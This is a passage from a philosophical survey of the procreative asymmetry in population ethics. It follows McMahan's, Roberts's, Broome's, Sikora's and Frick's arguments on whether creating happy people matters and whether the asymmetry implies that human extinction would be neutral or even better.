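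One could block this argument by denying that there is any reason to benefit people, but one would then have to deny it for existing people too. It seemed right to McMahan that preventing misery is more important than promoting happiness, but this more modest claim still leaves a weak reason to create happy people. He was inclined to accept this "Weak Asymmetry", which is compatible with his first wording of the Asymmetry in 1981 but not with his second.

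McMahan gives the fullest statement of his later position in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013). He now assumes that causing a person to exist can't be better or worse for that person, but holds that it can be good or bad for them. A person whose life is well worth living has received a "noncomparative" benefit. McMahan can therefore accept Narveson's point that nobody loses by never existing without inferring that nobody gains by existing.

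Such benefits might count in two ways. They might cancel the harms in the same life, which would explain why it is usually permissible to have a child who will suffer at times. They might also give us a reason to create the life. On the common-sense view, they seem to count only in the first way. The philosopher David Benatar thinks they count in neither, and McMahan answers him with a case in which we can give birth control to only one of two couples. One couple's child would live for two years in almost unrelieved pain. The other's would live happily for over eighty years but would suffer slightly more in total. If happiness can't cancel suffering, we ought to prevent the second child's life and let the first child be born.

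To show that noncomparative benefits also give us reasons, McMahan compares two choices, supposing that every life in them is equally good while it lasts:

- We can cause a person to exist who will live to 80, or let a different person come into existence who will live to 60.
- We can cause a person to exist who will live to 80, or cause nobody to exist.

Most people think that creating the person who would live 80 years is better than creating the one who would live 60 in the first choice, but no better than creating nobody in the second. The two 80-year lives are equally good, however. If creating nobody is no worse than creating a person who lives 80 years, and an 80-year life is better than a 60-year one, then creating nobody is better than creating a person who has 60 good years. Because that is absurd, McMahan concludes that creating the person is better in the second choice too.

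The argument resembles Broome's objection to neutrality, and it requires the outcomes to be precisely comparable. If having nobody is only *not worse*, in some rough sense, than having the 80-year life, the conclusion doesn't follow. McMahan is unsure whether the comparisons are rough in this way. Even if they are, he finds it puzzling that twenty extra good years could be a reason to create one person rather than another when eighty good years are no reason to create anyone. A policy of picking the best apples doesn't commit us to picking as many as possible, but if we had no reason to pick apples, we would have no reason to pick good ones. Someone who shares Frick's view could reply that creating people is more like making promises, since we should make only promises we can keep but needn't make any.

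McMahan's own conclusion raises a problem for him when we must choose between creating one person and saving another. Suppose we can either create someone who will live to 60 or save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80. Each act provides sixty good years, and McMahan assumes that everyone would save the 20-year-old. He therefore suggests that noncomparative benefits count for less than comparative ones.

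A discount doesn't remove the difficulty, because a large enough difference in years of life can outweigh it. If the new person would live to 80 and the person we could save would live only two more years, creating the new person still comes out ahead under a moderate discount. If all the years are equally good, saving comes out ahead only when a year for the new person counts for less than a fortieth of a year for the existing one.

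A discount this heavy causes a problem in another of McMahan's cases. We can either ensure that the next person to exist lives to 80, rather than a different person who would live to 40, or extend some future person's life from 60 to 65. McMahan finds it hard to accept that we might have more reason to provide the extra five years. On the same assumption, any discount greater than eightfold implies that we do. An additional discount for choices between creating someone and creating nobody could accommodate both judgements. McMahan mentions one, but he offers little support for it beyond our reluctance to count benefits in such choices.

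He also admits that a general reason to create happy people seems to imply Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. This was among the consequences of the Total View that had made the Asymmetry worth defending in 1981.

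## Whether the asymmetry makes human extinction a matter of indifference

On the last page of his 1967 paper, Narveson asks whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than an empty one. He thinks it would be no better "as such, at any rate on utilitarian grounds". Most of us would prefer the populated universe, especially since we couldn't live in an empty one, but he doesn't think this preference is a moral one. In his view, we have duties to people once they exist, but we have no duty to create new duties by creating more people.

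"As such" sets aside effects on people who exist anyway, which Narveson took seriously. He could think of only one case in which people might have a duty to have children, which is when the population would suffer unless it grew. Society could then perhaps require people to have children and punish those who could comply but didn't. He thought such cases exceedingly rare, but a world in which everyone stopped having children would probably be one, because the last people would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. "On utilitarian grounds" also limits his answer, since humanity might be worth preserving for reasons unrelated to happiness.

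### What would be bad about extinction

There are three possible objections to extinction. It could kill or otherwise harm the people alive at the time, it would prevent happy people from existing later, and it would end humanity, which may have value of its own. The neutrality claim removes only the second objection.

Some philosophers would reject more of the reasons against extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She counts the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people as reasons against extinction, but not the loss of future people or of civilisation. This seems to imply that extinction would not be wrong if it harmed and distressed nobody.

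Harm to the living can't easily explain why extinction seems worse than other disasters. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. In the closing chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, even though the last 1% is a small share of the deaths. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. Anyone who agrees with Parfit but accepts the neutrality claim has to explain the difference without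 appealing to the happiness of the people who would have lived.

Philosophers also use cases in which extinction is good for everyone alive. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes people who take it better off but infertile. In Roberts's version, if everyone takes it, existing people's wellbeing rises from level 8 to level 10, and the many future people who would have lived at level 10 never exist. Parfit later imagined that we could all live for a thousand years if we gave up having children. He expected two kinds of people to deny that the end of human history would then be bad: pessimists who think most lives contain too much suffering, and optimists who think most lives are good but that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody. The optimists' principle leads to Narveson's answer without relying on the pessimists' view of human life.

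McMahan considers extinction "the worst of all practically possible events, or outcomes". Roberts reports McMahan's argument from Glover's pill, which would benefit everyone alive but end humanity. If taking the pill would make things worse, McMahan argues, the explanation must lie in what happens to the people who would have had good lives. But someone could object to the pill because it would end humanity and still think that the happiness of possible people counts for nothing.

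### Why the full asymmetry seems to favour extinction

The neutrality claim makes the loss of future happiness a matter of indifference. Under the full asymmetry, future misery also counts against survival, so extinction seems preferable.

In *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?*, Sikora (1978) argued for the Total View on the grounds that any large group of new people will almost certainly include some with wretched lives. Suppose that of 1,000 new people, 990 would live at +50 and 10 at −20. If happiness and misery both count, creating the group scores +49,300. If only misery counts, it scores −200, and we ought not to create them unless somebody else benefits. Sikora thought it absurd that creating a large group is always wrong in itself, and concluded that creating happy people must have positive value.

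The same reasoning applies to everyone who might live after us. If a hundred billion people would exist and one in a hundred would be miserable, the billion miserable lives count against survival, and the other 99 billion don't count in its favor. Counting other beings could strengthen the case for extinction. Mogensen discusses the suffering people cause animals as a reason to take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable. He adds that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds, if we come to share the future with them and see them mainly as tools.

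Hermann Vetter had already reached a similar conclusion about having children. In *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics* (1969), he argued that utilitarianism needs further axioms to deal with creating people. The axioms he proposed imply that, considering only the child's welfare, it is morally preferable to have no children. He still recommended having none after taking the parents' welfare into account.

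Narveson's premises lead quickly to the conclusion that human extinction is a matter of indifference. A couple can break a duty by having a miserable child but not by staying childless. So, leaving aside effects on others, having a child can turn out worse than staying childless but never better. Vetter discussed Narveson's paper in a two-page note in *Mind* in 1971, and Narveson drafted a reply called "Sterility and Utility". Narveson's 1973 principle about duties we can carry out permits a couple to have a child if they know the child will be happy, but no couple can know that.

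McMahan replied to Sikora in 1981 that other things are rarely equal. For example, people want children, and their wishes may outweigh the misery of a few members of the next generation. This reply is weaker when the choice is between extinction and a long future. The wishes of people alive today can outweigh only a limited amount of misery, while the number of wretched lives grows with every generation. Later generations would also want children, but if humanity ends now, they will never exist to be disappointed. On the neutrality claim, the satisfaction they would get from having children is no reason to create them.

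McMahan admitted that the argument "does present a challenge". He found it implausible that creating a large and mostly happy group would be wrong if the effects on everyone else balanced out, but he had difficulty saying this without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

McMahan also gave two versions of the argument that concern a single child, and thought they might be more compelling. The first is about suffering, which every child experiences at times. If a child's happiness can't make up for its suffering, having the child is wrong unless somebody else benefits. But if it can, McMahan asked why that happiness isn't also a reason to have the child. The second is about the risk that a child will have a life worse than no life at all. If the much greater chance of a good life can outweigh this risk, it seems that chance should also count in favour of having the child.

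### Happiness that only cancels misery

In his 2009 essay, McMahan considered answering both questions with the idea that happiness can cancel misery without being a reason to create anyone. If a life contains 60 units of good and 40 of bad, 40 units of the good cancel the bad, and the remaining 20 give us no reason to create the life.

McMahan thought common sense had to assume something like this. Otherwise parents could justify having a child only by the benefits to other people, and procreation would be an "essentially selfish activity". But he called the assumption "strikingly ad hoc". When we help people who already exist, the good we do them both makes up for harm and gives us a reason to act. He didn't know why it should only make up for harm when we create people.

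In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer presents the similar idea that a person's future happiness can make it permissible to create that person despite some suffering, but can't make it required. Pressing a button that would create Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years, is wrong because his life would contain no happiness to make creating him permissible.

Reasons that permit an act without requiring it are familiar outside procreation. The pain of surgery can justify a man's refusal to give a kidney to a stranger, but it doesn't make giving the kidney wrong. This helps answer the charge that cancelling is ad hoc, though the comparison is imperfect because the man is entitled to avoid a burden on himself, while a child's happiness isn't a burden on anyone.

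Sikora's example also requires some people's happiness to cancel other people's misery, because the ten miserable people are at −20 even after their own happiness has cancelled as much of their misery as it can. The table shows what each assumption implies for the 1,000 new people, ignoring effects on anyone else.

| How happiness counts | Score | Result for the newcomers' sake |
|---|---|---|
| In full, as on the Total View | +49,300 | a reason to create them |
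| Not at all | −200 | a reason not to create them |
| Only by cancelling misery in the same life | −200 | a reason not to create them |
| Only by cancelling misery, including other people's | 0 | no reason either way |

McMahan suggests that happiness may cancel less than an equal amount of misery, because most people think it wrong to harm someone without consent to give that person an equal benefit. Discounting happiness would make little difference in Sikora's example, since even at a hundredth of its value, the happiness of the 990 would come to 495, more than enough to cancel the misery of the ten. The result depends on whether one person's happiness can cancel another's misery at all.

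Roberts tries to avoid relying on this. She discusses a more recent case of McMahan's in which we could populate a distant planet with a great many happy people and far fewer miserable ones. McMahan argues that the asymmetry would forbid this, but he thinks we are required to do it. Roberts thinks we are only permitted to, because the gamble is good for each possible person. With Sikora's numbers, each newcomer has a 99% chance of living at +50 and a 1% chance of living at −20, for an expected level of +49.3. She compares this to a risky choice for your own child, whose life would otherwise be at zero. If the choice would probably give the child a very good life, you may make it despite a small chance of disaster.

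The comparison relies on part of what Roberts needs to show. Your child already exists and would miss out on a good life if you did nothing. On the asymmetry, a person we never create misses nothing, so it isn't clear why the chance of happiness should make up for the risk of misery. If it can, we are back to McMahan's question about risk: why doesn't that chance also count in favour of creating the person?

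Roberts also separates what we may do from which outcome is better. She thinks we may populate the planet, even though the outcome is worse than if nobody goes there, because some of the people are miserable. She suggests that working to prevent extinction is likewise permissible even though some future people will have bad lives. But if we rank outcomes for the Earth the same way, extinction would be better when nobody else is affected. A defender of the asymmetry can therefore deny that we have a duty to bring about extinction and still have to accept that extinction would be better.

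### Whether extinction could be neutral

Broome's objection to neutrality about a single child also applies to the claim that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival. Extinction can't be exactly as good as a future in which a billion people live at level 1 and also exactly as good as one in which the same people live at level 2.

Broome infers that we can't ignore the loss of population when we judge how bad a disaster would be. At most one level of wellbeing can be exactly neutral. Adding people above that level makes the world better, and adding people below it makes the world worse. This rules out general indifference to extinction, but whether extinction would be bad depends on where the neutral level is and how well future people would live.

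Roberts replies that adding happy people makes things neither better nor worse, provided that no available alternative would be better for any of them. If the child could live at level 2, then creating it at level 1 is worse than either creating it at level 2 or having no child. If level 2 were unavailable, creating it at level 1 would be neutral.

This avoids the contradiction by making the comparison between two outcomes depend on what else we could do, but it has an awkward result for extinction. Suppose that future people would all be very happy, but one of them would have a toothache we could have prevented without making anyone worse off. Roberts counts a loss against an outcome if the person who suffers it exists there, and she gives the happiness of the others no weight against it. By that reasoning, the future with the toothache would be worse than no future at all. One of the ways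 she suggests of relaxing the restriction is to rule out morally unacceptable alternatives, but that wouldn't help here, because preventing a toothache is morally acceptable.

### How much weight future happiness would need

McMahan's later view is that we have some reason to create happy people, so he can say that extinction is bad because it prevents good lives. But this view also leaves him with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes from McMahan's unpublished paper on extinction. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction will be weaker than many of us think. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

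Large numbers can ease the first problem. Even if each possible happy life counted for only a fortieth as much as an existing person's life, a hundred billion of them would count for as much as 2.5 billion existing lives. But then the interests of possible people could outweigh serious harm to people who exist. Roberts worries that the same reasoning would allow us to make everyone much worse off for a tiny chance that humanity would survive forever.

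She also denies that McMahan's argument establishes even a weak reason. She agrees that possible people matter and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. Missing out on a good life by never existing therefore doesn't count, while living a miserable life does.

Roberts supports the distinction with an example about kittens. She doesn't think she could make up for neglecting the kitten in her hands by bringing another happy kitten, or even twenty, into existence. McMahan could accept this while giving the new kittens some small weight, since he too thinks that benefits to existing beings matter more. Roberts answers that he would then need to say how many new kittens would be enough. Her proposal resembles the earlier requirement that a wrong act must have a complainant,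 and it draws the same line as the asymmetry, so it supports the asymmetry only weakly. But it does show that McMahan can't simply assume that every loss of a possible life counts.

### The value of humanity itself

Sikora used another example to bring out the difference between losing happy lives and losing humanity. A nuclear war has left a few survivors whose lives are barely worth living. They are sterile, but by making sacrifices they could raise many "test-tube babies" who would live happily. Sikora argued that a theory that doesn't require the sacrifice leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, because it favours a world in which people are barely happy.

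McMahan pointed out in 1981 that this isn't the Repugnant Conclusion, since the world without the babies has fewer people and less total happiness. He also suspected that features of the story were influencing our reaction. The survivors are so badly off that the sacrifice would make their lives not worth living, and if they refuse, the human race dies out. Many people might think that we needn't make sacrifices just to add happy people but must do so to prevent extinction. McMahan thought the example would lose much of its force if the survivors could instead repopulate the world gradually without sacrifice.

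If he is right, our reaction to the survivors is poor evidence that each additional happy life matters, but it may be better evidence that people care about humanity's survival. McMahan also warned that our intuitions about population seem to come from other areas of life, partly because people in the past rarely considered that humans might cause their own extinction.

Bennett, who shared Narveson's view of happy children, wanted humanity to continue but regarded this as a personal preference without a basis in moral principle. Frick makes a moral case for humanity's survival in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), arguing that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to its value is to sustain it. This fits his defence of the asymmetry, in which he had already denied that we should produce as much as possible of whatever is valuable. For example, someone who values tigers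 may want the species to survive without wanting as many tigers as the world can hold.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) object to Frick's denial that the loss of happy future lives helps make extinction wrong. They point out that he and Finneron-Burns both assume that a merely possible person can't be harmed by never existing and so has no claim to exist. Frick's case for preserving humanity doesn't depend on that assumption, so someone who rejects the assumption could accept both his case and the loss of happy future lives as reasons against extinction.

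It is less clear what we would need to preserve. The paper *‘Humanity’* distinguishes the everyday sense of the word, all living human beings, from a scientific sense of "human" that covers any member of the genus *Homo*. Humanity in the scientific sense could outlast our own species. But if we value art, science or moral understanding, the survival of human bodies without them would preserve little of what we care about.

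Frick's reason for preventing extinction is also not a direct reason to have a large population. Ten thousand people in each generation could keep humanity going as surely as ten billion, if they were safe from disasters and could maintain what makes humanity valuable. Under the asymmetry, future misery also still counts against survival, even if humanity is valuable. Unless future happiness can cancel that misery, humanity's value has to outweigh it, and the longer humanity lasts, the more misery there will be.
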